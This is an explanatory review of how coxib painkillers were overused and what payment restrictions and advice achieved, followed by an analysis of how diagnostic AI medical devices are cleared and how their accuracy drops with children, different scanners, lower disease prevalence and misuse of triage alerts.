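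*Observational study of upper gastrointestinal haemorrhage in elderly patients given selective cyclo-oxygenase-2* (2002) provides real estimates of these risks. It followed people in Ontario aged 66 or over who had just started an NSAID, along with 100,000 who took none. After adjustment for other differences, people on older NSAIDs were admitted to hospital for bleeding at 4.0 times the non-users' rate, compared with 1.9 times for rofecoxib and 1.0 times for celecoxib. With rofecoxib, bleeding would rise if new users outnumbered people switching from older NSAIDs by more than about 2.3 to one. With celecoxib it would not rise, although the margin of error allows a bleeding rate of up to 1.6 times that of non-users.

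The amount of switching varied. Judging by Joshua and colleagues' figures, rheumatology patients probably included fewer new users than switchers, so total bleeding in that group should have fallen. The pattern among older people in Ontario was very different.

### What happened in Ontario and British Columbia

*Gastrointestinal bleeding after the introduction of COX 2 inhibitors* (Mamdani, Juurlink and colleagues, 2004) examined records for more than 1.3 million Ontarians aged 66 or over. The share who received an NSAID in a six-month period rose from 14.0% just before the province began paying for coxibs to 19.8% in early 2002. That amounted to over 90,000 extra users a year, and coxibs accounted for all of the growth. Admissions for bleeding in the upper digestive tract had been falling, but they rose from 15.4 to 17.0 per 10,000 people, an estimated increase of more than 650 admissions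 a year.

Because a rise in one province could have had many causes, researchers compared Ontario with British Columbia, where the public drug plan was much less willing to pay for coxibs. For each 120-day interval from January 1996 to November 2002, they counted the people aged 66 or over who received any NSAID and the hospital admissions for upper digestive bleeding. They used the trends from before coxibs arrived to project what would have happened without them.

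The share of older people on an NSAID rose from 10.9% to 16.5% in Ontario (a 51% increase) and from 8.7% to 10.9% in British Columbia (a 25% increase). The Ontario figures are lower than in the 2004 study because use was measured over a shorter interval, so fewer occasional users were counted. In both provinces the growth came entirely from new use of coxibs, with no net switching from older drugs. Bleeding admissions in Ontario were about 2 per 10,000 older people above the projected rate. In British Columbia they did not change significantly from about 13.6 per 10,000, and the difference between the provinces was statistically significant.

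The article puts Ontario's increase over the projection at about 16% in the abstract but about 26% in the body. The lower figure fits the other numbers better. If 2 extra admissions per 10,000 were a 26% increase, the expected rate would have been under 8 per 10,000, far below the rate in British Columbia. A 16% increase implies an expected rate of 12.5 per 10,000.

Ontario began paying for celecoxib and rofecoxib in April 2000 as "limited use" drugs, for patients who had tried at least three older NSAIDs without success or had a serious stomach or bowel problem. The prescribing doctor only had to state that the patient qualified. British Columbia listed the drugs in August 2000 as a fourth-line treatment, and its drug plan paid only after approving a doctor's written request.

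Patients in Ontario often received coxibs without meeting the province's strict criteria. *Is There a Tension between Clinical Practice and Reimbursement Policy?* (Raina, Gafni and colleagues, 2007) used the CANOAR records of 102 family doctors and 2,147 osteoarthritis patients aged 65 or over. Of the patients who received a limited-use drug to protect the stomach, nearly always a coxib, 66% did not meet the criteria. Some of these patients had private insurance or may have paid for the drug themselves, and some doctors may have wrongly stated that a patient qualified.

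The rule did influence some doctors. Raina and colleagues identified 62 whose prescribing varied with their patients' insurance. These doctors chose a restricted drug in 57% of prescriptions for patients without coverage, a rate 24% lower than for patients with it. The other 40 mostly prescribed the same way for patients with or without coverage, partly because the researchers had sorted doctors by how they treated patients without coverage.

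A doctor who broke the province's rule could have been following medical advice, so breaking it was not necessarily overuse. Canadian guidelines recommended either a coxib or a stomach-protecting drug for older patients on NSAIDs, while the drug plan's criteria called for most of them to try three older NSAIDs before a coxib.

### Whether the extra users can explain the extra bleeding

The 2002 risk estimates let us check whether the new coxib users could have caused Ontario's increase. The projection implies that, without coxibs, about 1,000 in every 10,000 older Ontarians would have been on an NSAID. By the end of the study, about 640 more per 10,000 were taking one than projected.

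If a non-user's risk of bleeding counts as one unit, the 9,000 non-users contribute 9,000 units and the 1,000 people on older NSAIDs contribute 4,000, for a total of 13,000. If all 640 extra people took rofecoxib, each would add 0.9 of a unit, and the total would rise by 576 units.

| Assumption about the 640 extra users | Expected rise in bleeding |
|---|---|
| All took celecoxib | 0% |
| Celecoxib and rofecoxib in the proportions of the 2002 cohort | 2% |
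| All took rofecoxib | 4% |
| All had the same risk as users of older NSAIDs | 15% |
| Rise reported for Ontario | 16% or 26% |

Based on the best estimates of each drug's risk, new coxib users account for only about an eighth of the smaller reported increase, which was 16%. Even if every new user had taken rofecoxib and its risk were at the top of the margin of error, the expected rise would be only 9%.

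New users may have been frailer than average, and a drug that doubles the risk of bleeding causes more extra bleeds among people whose risk is already high. But this would explain a 16% rise only if their risk before treatment was 3.6 times the average, assuming they all took rofecoxib, or about eight times, assuming they took the usual mixture of drugs.

Another possible explanation appears in a letter under The BMJ's *Gastrointestinal bleeding after the introduction of COX 2 inhibitors* (2004). Mitch Gandelman, a vice-president of Pfizer, which sold celecoxib, pointed out that Mamdani and colleagues had counted a third drug, meloxicam, as a COX-2 inhibitor. Ontario added meloxicam to its list in March 2001, and by the following winter it accounted for 51% of new users in the group. Gandelman cited British data in which coxibs caused less bleeding than older NSAIDs but meloxicam did not.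 If half of the 640 extra users took meloxicam and it was as risky as an older NSAID, the expected rise would be about 8%, half the reported increase. But meloxicam arrived too late to explain the earlier part of the rise.

Gandelman also argued that coxibs may have attracted patients who were already likely to bleed. This is a good objection to comparing coxib users with other patients, but it doesn't explain a rise across Ontario, because the province's count already included those patients' bleeds before coxibs arrived. His preferred measure, bleeds per NSAID prescription, would have fallen, but it would also fall in the last row of the invented example, where total bleeding rises.

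Another letter-writer asked why admissions for heart failure had not risen in Ontario, even though NSAIDs are known to cause it and Mamdani's own group had found a higher risk with rofecoxib. The effect was probably too small to detect. Even a drug that doubled a person's risk would raise the provincial rate by only about 6% if 6% of people started taking it. In British Columbia, the extra users would likewise have raised bleeding by only 1% to 6%, so the absence of a significant rise there doesn't prove that the province escaped harm.

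The comparison also covers only two provinces, which already differed in their use of NSAIDs. It has no data on over-the-counter drugs such as aspirin and ibuprofen, or on pain relief, which some of the new users presumably got. There is strong evidence that looser rules led to much wider use. Wider use probably caused some additional bleeding, but much of Ontario's increase in bleeding seems to have had another cause.

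### Heart attacks and strokes

The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Van Staa and colleagues report 21 stomach events per 1,000 patients per year on rofecoxib and 45 on naproxen. But patients on rofecoxib had about four times the risk of a heart attack as those on naproxen, a result that *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* lists among the early warnings.

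VIGOR's results, published in 2000, did not settle whether rofecoxib was dangerous. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could have arisen because rofecoxib caused them or because naproxen prevented them. The patients also took 50 mg a day, twice the standard dose.

The APPROVe trial removed both doubts. It tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon, comparing 25 mg a day with a placebo. Rawson and colleagues report that the risk of a heart attack was about twice as high on rofecoxib, and that Merck withdrew the drug. In December 2004 the US National Cancer Institute stopped a similar trial of celecoxib because major cardiovascular events were 2.5 times as common as on placebo.

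*What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) gives lower estimates from observational studies, with a relative risk of a cardiovascular event of 1.26 for rofecoxib and 0.96 for celecoxib. Many people in ordinary practice take lower doses than trial patients, or take the tablets only occasionally, which could explain part of the difference. Some older NSAIDs, particularly diclofenac, had larger cardiovascular effects than some coxibs in observational data on 3.5 million patients cited in *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), cyxlooxygenase-2 selective inhibitors (coxibs) and gastrointestinal harm*.

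According to pooled trials, treating 1,000 patients for a year with rofecoxib instead of an older NSAID would prevent about six serious stomach complications but cause about three more heart attacks or strokes. Using celecoxib instead of an older NSAID would prevent 12 stomach complications and two heart attacks or strokes.

These figures suggest that prescribing rofecoxib to low-risk patients, which had seemed merely poor value, may have done more harm than good. Among 1,000 such patients in Britain, a coxib would prevent one or two ulcers or similar events each year, and three extra heart attacks or strokes would outweigh that benefit. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because people with a low risk of ulcers tend to be younger and to have healthier hearts than trial patients.

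Selecting patients better by stomach risk would not have solved the problem. Rawson and colleagues compared 9,000 new coxib users in 11 American health plans with 18,000 people on older NSAIDs. Cardiovascular disease was more common among the coxib users (42% against 37%), and a larger share of them had been hospitalized for it (3.9% against 2.1%). The coxib users were about three years older on average, which explains some of the gap.

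Age and poor general health raise the risk of both ulcers and heart attacks, so guidelines that reserved coxibs for older and sicker people would have steered the drugs towards patients with a higher cardiac risk, even if doctors never considered the heart. A doctor who followed such a guideline perfectly would have avoided overuse but still exposed vulnerable patients to a danger the guideline did not cover.

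### How well restrictions and advice worked

British Columbia's approach is known in the United States as prior authorisation, which means the insurer pays for a drug only if it has approved the request beforehand. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, provides a larger test because each state sets its own rules. In *Differential effect of early or late implementation of prior authorization policies*, Roughead, Zhang and colleagues (2006) compared coxib use in 35 state programmes up to September 2003, measured in defined daily doses, a standard unit for one day's treatment.

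| Medicaid policy | States | Daily doses per 1,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted coxibs from the start | 6 | 10.9 |
| Restricted them more than two years later | 12 | 23.0 before, 13.9 after |
| Never restricted them | 17 | 29.0 |

States that never restricted coxibs used nearly three times as much as states that restricted them from the start. Part of the gap may reflect differences between doctors, since states with cautious doctors might also have been quicker to adopt restrictions. That explanation works less well for the 12 states that added restrictions later, where use fell by 40% and within a year was approaching the level in the early states. Doctors could evidently still change their habits after two years of unrestricted prescribing.

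These figures measure the quantity of coxibs, not who took them. A 40% fall could mean that doctors stopped giving coxibs to low-risk patients or gave fewer to everyone. Roughead and colleagues noted that the effects on patients' health were unknown.

Other evidence on the side effects of prior authorisation is mixed. When Tennessee's Medicaid programme began to require it for brand-name NSAIDs, its spending on NSAIDs fell by 53% with no recorded rise in medical or hospital costs. *Interventions designed to improve the quality and efficiency of medication use*, a review of research from 2001 to 2007, describes two studies of prior authorisation for coxibs. In one, coxib use fell significantly and use of stomach-protecting drugs fell slightly. In the other, patients used fewer medicines but made more visits to hospitals and emergency departments. If the policy caused those visits, their cost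 offset some of the savings on drugs.

Advice restrained use much less than control over payment did. Australia began subsidising coxibs in 2000, with guidance to reserve them for patients who had a history of stomach disease, were elderly or took certain other medicines. The number of people using them rose to about 250,000 in 2004. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* interprets this as a sign that doctors were not following the guidance.

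A randomised trial in Portugal tested a more active form of advice (Pinto, Heleno and colleagues, 2018, *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*). It assigned 38 family practices with 239 doctors to one of two groups. In the first group, a trained colleague visited the doctors three times, for 15 to 20 minutes each, to discuss a different prescribing guideline at each visit. The NSAID guideline recommended coxibs only for patients at raised risk of stomach problems who could not tolerate an older NSAID with a protective drug. Doctors in the other group could read the same guidelines on a government website.

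Eighteen months later, coxibs made up 12.1% of the NSAIDs prescribed by doctors who had been visited and 13.1% of those prescribed by the other doctors, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap had been wider at six months (11.6% against 15.7%), but it was not significant then either, and the visited doctors had started 1.5 percentage points lower. The visits may have had a modest effect that faded, or no effect, and they saved no money.

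The trial is an imperfect guide to what such visits could have done in 2001. By 2014 coxibs made up only about 14% of these doctors' NSAID prescribing, which left little overuse to remove. Pinto and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of five percentage points, which would have required cutting that share by more than a third. Most of the practices they approached did not take part, and those that did may have been the more careful ones. The plan for the trial, *An open cluster-randomized, 18-month trial to compare the effectiveness of educational outreach* (Pinto, Heleno and colleagues, 2014), cited a review in which such visits improved prescribing by a median of 4.8%, but even that is small compared with the change in the Medicaid states.

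Early warnings about heart risks did not reverse the growth in coxib use either. VIGOR's results were public by the end of 2000, but Dai and colleagues found that the coxib share in American practice still rose in 2001 and held steady in 2002. The warnings may have helped stop further growth, though use might have leveled off anyway.

Withdrawing rofecoxib ended its use but had less effect on demand for similar drugs. *Actions following adverse drug events* tracked prescriptions for Australians with government concession cards. After the withdrawal, use of celecoxib first rose and then fell sharply, while use of meloxicam grew over the following year. In the second half of 2006, Australia began to subsidise a new coxib, lumiracoxib. Doctors adopted it faster than they had adopted meloxicam in 2002, before rofecoxib was withdrawn, and its use had nearly caught up with that of celecoxib and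 meloxicam when it too left the market just over a year later.

### What restraint cost high-risk patients

Taking a patient with a past ulcer off a coxib is safe for the stomach only if the replacement is too. Based on van Staa and colleagues' figures, moving 1,000 high-risk patients from rofecoxib to an older NSAID without a stomach-protecting drug would cause about five more stomach events a year and prevent perhaps three heart attacks or strokes. Although this trade-off was avoidable, many patients would accept it, since a heart attack is often worse than an ulcer.

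An older NSAID combined with a proton pump inhibitor was a reasonable substitute for a COX-2 inhibitor. *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), cyxlooxygenase-2 selective inhibitors (coxibs) and gastrointestinal harm* describes two trials in people whose bleeding ulcers had recently healed. Over six months, 4.2% of those on celecoxib and 6.0% of those on the combination had serious complications. There were too few complications to tell whether the treatments really differed.

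However, doctors often failed to prescribe the second drug. The review estimated that three-quarters of at-risk patients went without protection. Most of the studies behind that estimate date from 2000 to 2002, but the review found no evidence of improvement by 2006. If this pattern continued after rofecoxib's withdrawal, most at-risk patients who returned to an older NSAID would have had no stomach protection.

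Patients also stopped taking the protective drug. In a Dutch study of 784 people who received an NSAID with an acid-reducing medicine, about 40% of those on proton pump inhibitors were no longer taking them as prescribed after a year, and about 60% after two years. A coxib avoids this problem because the patient takes only one tablet.

*Encouraging physician appropriate prescribing of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory therapies* (Doupe, Katz and colleagues, 2004) describes a plan to address underuse as well as overuse. Family doctors in Manitoba received a chart of their own prescribing, which showed the proportion of patients whose treatment matched the guidelines, and an invitation to a workshop. Doctors could raise that proportion by taking low-risk patients off coxibs or by giving high-risk patients either a coxib or a protective drug. Merck's Canadian subsidiary paid for the trial and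 stood to gain if doctors corrected underuse more readily than overuse.

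## How a diagnostic AI tool's scope is set and how it fails outside it

Coxibs relieved pain about as well in low-risk patients as in anyone else, so a doctor who ignored the guidelines still knew roughly how much relief to expect. AI tools are less predictable. A tool may miss more disease or raise more false alarms when used on patients, scanners or tasks that its developer never tested, often with no sign on the screen that anything has changed. The potential harm depends on whether clinicians can find out where a tool's limits lie, and on how quickly its accuracy falls beyond them.

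### From test data to label

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic AI tool in the United States usually takes one of two routes through the FDA. Under the 510(k) route, it shows that the tool is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market (the predicate). This does not necessarily require clinical testing (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*). The De Novo route is for a new kind of device with no predicate. The company must show directly that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA sets rules, called special controls, that later devices of the same kind must also meet.

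Nearly all AI tools take the 510(k) route. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, counted 952 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to November 2024. Of these, 925 had come through 510(k), 23 through De Novo, and only four through premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices. The median review took 134 days for 510(k) and 264 days for De Novo.

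In February 2018, ContaCT, a stroke tool made by Viz.ai, went through the FDA's De Novo process, which led the agency to create a category for triage software. ContaCT checks CT scans taken after an injection of dye for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries, and alerts a specialist by phone if it suspects one. According to the FDA's decision summary, republished by Innolitics, Viz.ai tested the software on 300 stored scans from two American sites, and about half the scans showed a blockage. It flagged 87.8% of patients with a blockage (its sensitivity) and left unflagged 89.6% of those without one (its specificity). In 44 cases with usable records, the alert took 7 minutes on average, while radiologists had taken 59 minutes to notify the specialist.

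This test largely set the tool's validated scope. Every scan came from a patient over 22 assessed for a suspected stroke, and the label names the same group. Viz.ai could exclude scans with metal in the brain, badly timed dye or slices thicker than 0.625 millimetres, and the label also lists technical exclusions.

The FDA accepted that ContaCT would miss some blockages, because radiologists would still read every scan in the usual way. A missed case therefore carried "no risk compared to standard of care". The summary lists use on the wrong patients, with incompatible scanners and for diagnosis among the tool's risks, but the FDA relied on testing and labelling to control them. The FDA's safety argument depends on doctors keeping to the intended use.

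Triage software affects how soon a doctor looks at a scan but does not mark the suspicious spot. Detection software (CADe) marks possible lesions while the doctor reads the image. Diagnostic software (CADx) gives a score or category for the likelihood of disease. Some products both detect and diagnose, and a few autonomous ones give a result without a doctor reading the image. Their algorithms can be similar, but the evidence behind them differs. Viz.ai ran no study of how doctors read scans with ContaCT's help, because the tool's only output was an alert. A doctor who treats that alert as a diagnosis is using the tool in a way the company did not test.

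### What the written scope leaves out

Clinicians who want to know a tool's limits would normally start with its intended use statement. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, collected these statements for 139 radiology products with a CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union. They checked each statement for six items: the medical condition, the body part, the patients, the user, the setting and the way the tool works. Only seven statements had all six. Just 29 named the patient population, and 24 named the setting. Of the 18 triage tools, only two had statements that specified the patients. One product's statement described it simply as "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities".

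In thirteen statements, the disclaimers conflicted with the claims. One chest X-ray tool provides a list of suspected findings but is "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device", although doctors would probably use the list to make a diagnosis.

These statements date from 2022, and most of the products held certificates under older European rules. The statements specified the intended patients for 10 of the 32 products certified under the current regulation (31%), compared with 19 of the other 107 (18%). That suggests some improvement, though the numbers are small. The result also depends on what researchers look for. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) found full information on intended use for 11 of 14 European products, but it checked only for the task, the type of image and the output, so a product could pass even if its intended patients weren't specified.

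In a newer American count, Zapotoczny and colleagues found a similar gap, with 565 of 948 statements (60%) not mentioning age. Only 42 devices had labels that specifically covered people under 18, while another 102 had labels for all ages or for adults and children in general. Federal rules on device labels, unlike those on drug labels, contain no instructions about age.

If a tool's label doesn't specify an age range, a doctor who runs it on a three-year-old may be acting on-label even if the developer tested it only on adults. A label that includes children is not always reliable either. Nelson, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *The Need for Informed Use of AI-Enabled Devices in Pediatric Patients*, explain that test data must support a device's indications. Yet in their illustrative case, a doctor finds a tool labelled for adults and children and learns from the manufacturer that its youngest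 test patient was 12. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, cite a count of 149 devices labelled for children in 2024. Developers had included children in the validation data for 28 of them and had used only adults for 22. The other 99 had no information on whether children were included.

Doctors who look for the test data behind a device's label often find little. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the public summaries for 95.5% of 691 FDA-cleared devices did not report the demographics of the people studied. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined standalone tests of 20 products in Japan. None had complete information on age, sex and ethnicity or nationality, and 16 had only the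 number of cases. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) identified 36 eye-imaging tools approved in Europe, Australia or the United States and found no published evidence of performance for seven. Of the regulators in those places, only the FDA had made public the trials behind its approvals.

### How much evidence lies behind authorisation

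*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), is the most recent census and covers every AI-enabled device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function, while 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for such outcomes. Radiology accounted for 1,059 devices but only three of the linked trials. The trials almost always excluded children, and nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup of patients.

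Some of the other 1,323 devices had probably been tested too. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed unregistered studies and probably many trials that began after authorisation. Windecker and colleagues used a broader measure. Of 903 devices authorised by August 2024, 505 had reported some study of clinical performance, 218 had stated that there was none, and 180 had not said. Where the study design was clear, about four in five studies used existing records or scans. Manufacturers had therefore tested at least half of the devices for accuracy. But only 117 of the 505 studies gave results by age group, so doctors cannot tell from the rest whether a device is accurate for patients of a particular age.

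The shortage of outcome trials also matters because tests on stored scans can show how often software is right, but not what doctors will do with its answers or whether their patients will be better off. Researchers found rofecoxib's heart risk in the VIGOR trial because they tracked what happened to thousands of patients.

Devices with weak evidence may also be more likely to be recalled. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the same 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Other differences between the devices could explain much of this gap, since those that included hardware had far more recalls than software alone. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the researchers modeled the one-year recall risk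 as 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely. Problems with how people used the device were reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than any other kind of problem, though this category is broader than out-of-scope use.

### Different patients

An AI tool learns which patterns in an image are associated with disease in the people whose scans its developer collected. In other people, the disease may look different, or healthy anatomy may resemble disease. The best evidence of this comes from children, because researchers have often run tools developed for adults on children's scans without changing the tools.

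Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 such studies, and accuracy was lower in children in all but two. Some of the worst results were for lung nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer. They cite a study by Hardie and colleagues in which one program's sensitivity fell from 84% in adults to 68% in children, and another's from 96% to 53%. The nodules averaged 5.4 millimetres across in children and 11.0 millimetres in adults, so the software was being used on smaller nodules than it had been trained to detect.

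Accuracy usually falls furthest in the youngest children. Candemir and colleagues, also in the review, used a program made for adults to outline the lungs on chest X-rays. Its score for overlap with the correct outline was 95% in adults, 94% at ages 11 to 18, 83% at ages 2 to 11, and 37% below age 2. A label that says "adults and children" does not distinguish between the three age groups of children.

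The same pattern appears with Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial chest X-ray tool. In a study included in the review, Shin and colleagues found it 87.5% accurate in patients up to 18. When they excluded children aged 2 and under, and enlarged hearts as a finding, accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the 97% to 99% that the manufacturer reported for adults. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a German hospital. The tool's European approval starts at age 14, so nearly all of this use would have been off-label.

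The tool still performed well overall, with an AUC of 0.94 out of a possible 1. The AUC is equivalent to the C statistic in the Medicare study of coxibs. At the cut-off recommended for adults, sensitivity was 87.5% and specificity was 82.3%. Specificity was 90% at ages 7 to 14 but only 74% at ages 2 to 6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the software sometimes flagged the thymus, a gland that is large in young children, as an enlarged heart or a mass.

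The tool scores each finding from 0 to 100, and for adults it reports anything above 15. Agarwal and colleagues found that a cut-off of 44.5 worked better for the children, raising specificity to 92.4% and lowering sensitivity to 80.0%. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same X-rays they tested it on. Even so, the tool worked nearly as well for a ten-year-old as for an adult, so a label's age limit can be stricter than the evidence requires.

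Thyroid tools gave mixed results in children. One had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in children in South Korea and the United States, almost the same as in adults. Another kept its sensitivity of about 87%, but its specificity fell from 52% in adults to 36% in children. A doctor could not have predicted from the labels which tool would work in children. Many of the studies in the review came from single hospitals or highly selected patients, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

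Patients can also fall outside the tested range because of the form of their disease. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (2026) describes a study at several hospitals in which stroke software found more than 87.3% of blockages in the first segment of a major brain artery but only 69.2% of those in its smaller branches. Some patients with blockages in these branches would still benefit from surgery to remove the clot.

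### Different scanners and hospitals

Software reads an image as numbers, which depend on the scanner and on the program that processes its signal. The same breast can therefore get a different score on another manufacturer's machine. If all the scores shift together, the tool still ranks sick patients above healthy ones, but the cut-off flags too many patients or too few. Staff can correct this by moving the cut-off. If the ranking gets worse, no cut-off will restore the lost accuracy.

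Both problems seem to have arisen in Switzerland. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites. The tool scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers first flagged every mammogram that scored 23 or more, and then chose the best cut-off for each type of machine.

| Machine | Median score | Sensitivity, one cut-off for all | Sensitivity, own cut-off |
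|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 65.7% | 77.1% |

The Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers, but the gap between Philips and Siemens at the common cut-off is too large to explain by chance. The training images are a more likely cause than the difficulty of the Philips images. An executive at the manufacturer told the researchers that most of the training images had come from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and radiologists working without AI had a sensitivity of 94.3% on the Philips images. A lower cut-off recovered some but not all of the sensitivity lost on Philips machines.

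Google's mammography tool performed better. A team that included Google researchers tested it on the records of 115,973 women from five British screening services (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The tool flagged 54% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The results were similar at all five services.

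Kelly and colleagues then ran the tool in the background at 12 London sites, without affecting patients' care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The tool still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98. But the team had set the cut-off using mammograms from about 2016, and by 2023 the images and the women attending had changed. After the team adjusted the cut-off, the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

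Even a change to the same machine can alter an AI tool's results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a British regional programme in which the vendor's cut-off would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local adjustment lowered this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. Differences that could affect an AI tool in this way may be common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found a range of image-processing versions and settings across 498 British systems, although it did not measure their effect on any AI tool.

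A clinic would easily notice a false-alarm rate of 48%, but a fall in sensitivity is harder to notice because a missed cancer may take months or years to appear. The Philips machines in Switzerland would have produced fewer alarms than the others, and a busy department could easily have taken that as an improvement.

Studies of many tools suggest that accuracy usually falls somewhat in new hospitals but does not collapse. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) pooled studies of software that detects bleeding in the brain and found that the sensitivity of commercial products was about 8 percentage points lower in real-world use than in controlled tests. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) found that most tools still had an AUC of at least 0.90 on outside data, and that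 specificity and calibration often worsened more than sensitivity.

*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) reports a larger gap, with a sensitivity of 77% for commercial tools and 88% for others. All the commercial tools were tested on data from outside their developers' own collections, while many of the others were not, so the 88% is probably too high. Results are more encouraging for one stroke tool, JLK-LVO. In *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package* (2025), it had a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 90.4% among 796 patients, most of them from six university hospitals.

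### Different disease frequency

A tool can keep exactly the same sensitivity and specificity and still become much less useful, because the meaning of a result depends on how common the disease is. If *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *p* is the proportion of people tested who have the disease, then:

Positive predictive value = *Se* × *p* ÷ (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

Negative predictive value = *Sp* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*Sp* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *Se*) × *p*)

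The first formula divides correct alarms by all alarms, and the second divides correct negative results by all negative results. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity moves from a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, to general practice, where 1% do.

| Among 10,000 people tested | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
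| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| Correct negatives | 8,100 | 8,910 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.8% | 99.9% |

Half of the tool's alarms are correct in the clinic, but only about one in twelve is correct in general practice, even though the software makes errors at the same rate in both settings. A doctor who learned to trust the tool in the clinic would trust its alarms far too much in general practice.

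Developers often test their tools where disease is common so that they can collect enough cases. About half of the scans in ContaCT's test showed a blockage, and at that frequency its measured accuracy implies that 89% of alerts are correct. If one patient in ten had a blockage, the figure would be 48%. For another stroke tool, *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* (2026) reports that 80 of 87 alerts (92%) were correct in a group where 105 of 159 patients had a blockage, and estimates that this share would fall to 71.5% if 30% of patients had one. The same formula gives about 24% if 5% had one.

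Population screening is the extreme case. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (2026) cites Taiwanese programmes in which 0.9% to 2.2% of people had a highly suspicious mouth lesion or one that needed referral. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screened these populations, only 8% to 17% of its alarms would be correct. That rate can be acceptable if an alarm leads to a quick check by a specialist, but it is much less acceptable if an alarm leads directly to surgery.

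Overuse and out-of-scope use overlap when a doctor runs a tool on many low-risk patients, as doctors gave coxibs to people with healthy stomachs. Disease is then less common among the patients tested, so each positive result is less trustworthy. In the table, moving to the low-risk group cuts the number of cases found by 90% but slightly raises the number of false alarms. The inattention that led to coxib overuse could therefore cause diagnostic errors even if no doctor used the tool off-label.

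### Different task

A negative predictive value of 99% for triage software is high mainly because most people tested are healthy, so it is weak evidence that the software can rule disease out. If 10% of patients have the disease, software that never flagged anyone would have a negative predictive value of 90%. If 1% have it, the value would be 99%. The relevant measure for patients who do have the disease is sensitivity, the share of them that the software flags.

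If triage software with 90% sensitivity and specificity is run on scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a brain bleed, it leaves 820 scans unflagged. Of those 820 patients, 810 have no bleed, so 98.8% of the software's negatives are correct, but the other 10 do have one. When the software is used as intended, their scans stay in the ordinary queue and a radiologist reads them later. If a doctor instead treats the missing flag as an all-clear, those 10 patients may go home without anyone catching the error.

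On average, real stroke tools are no better than this example. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026) pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 87% (margin of error 76% to 93%), so the tools missed about one blockage in eight. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a direct comparison in which two leading products missed 22% and 26% of blockages, though the comparison included only 50 patients.

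The negative predictive value is not always high. In the stroke study with 105 blockages among 159 patients, 25 of the 72 negative results were wrong. An unflagged scan should have reassured doctors least there, where they would have had the strongest reasons to suspect a blockage. The FDA's argument that a missed case does no harm depends on the scan still getting its usual reading, so it fails once a doctor relies on an unflagged result instead. The agency has since reminded clinicians in a letter that stroke triage software cannot rule out a blockage.

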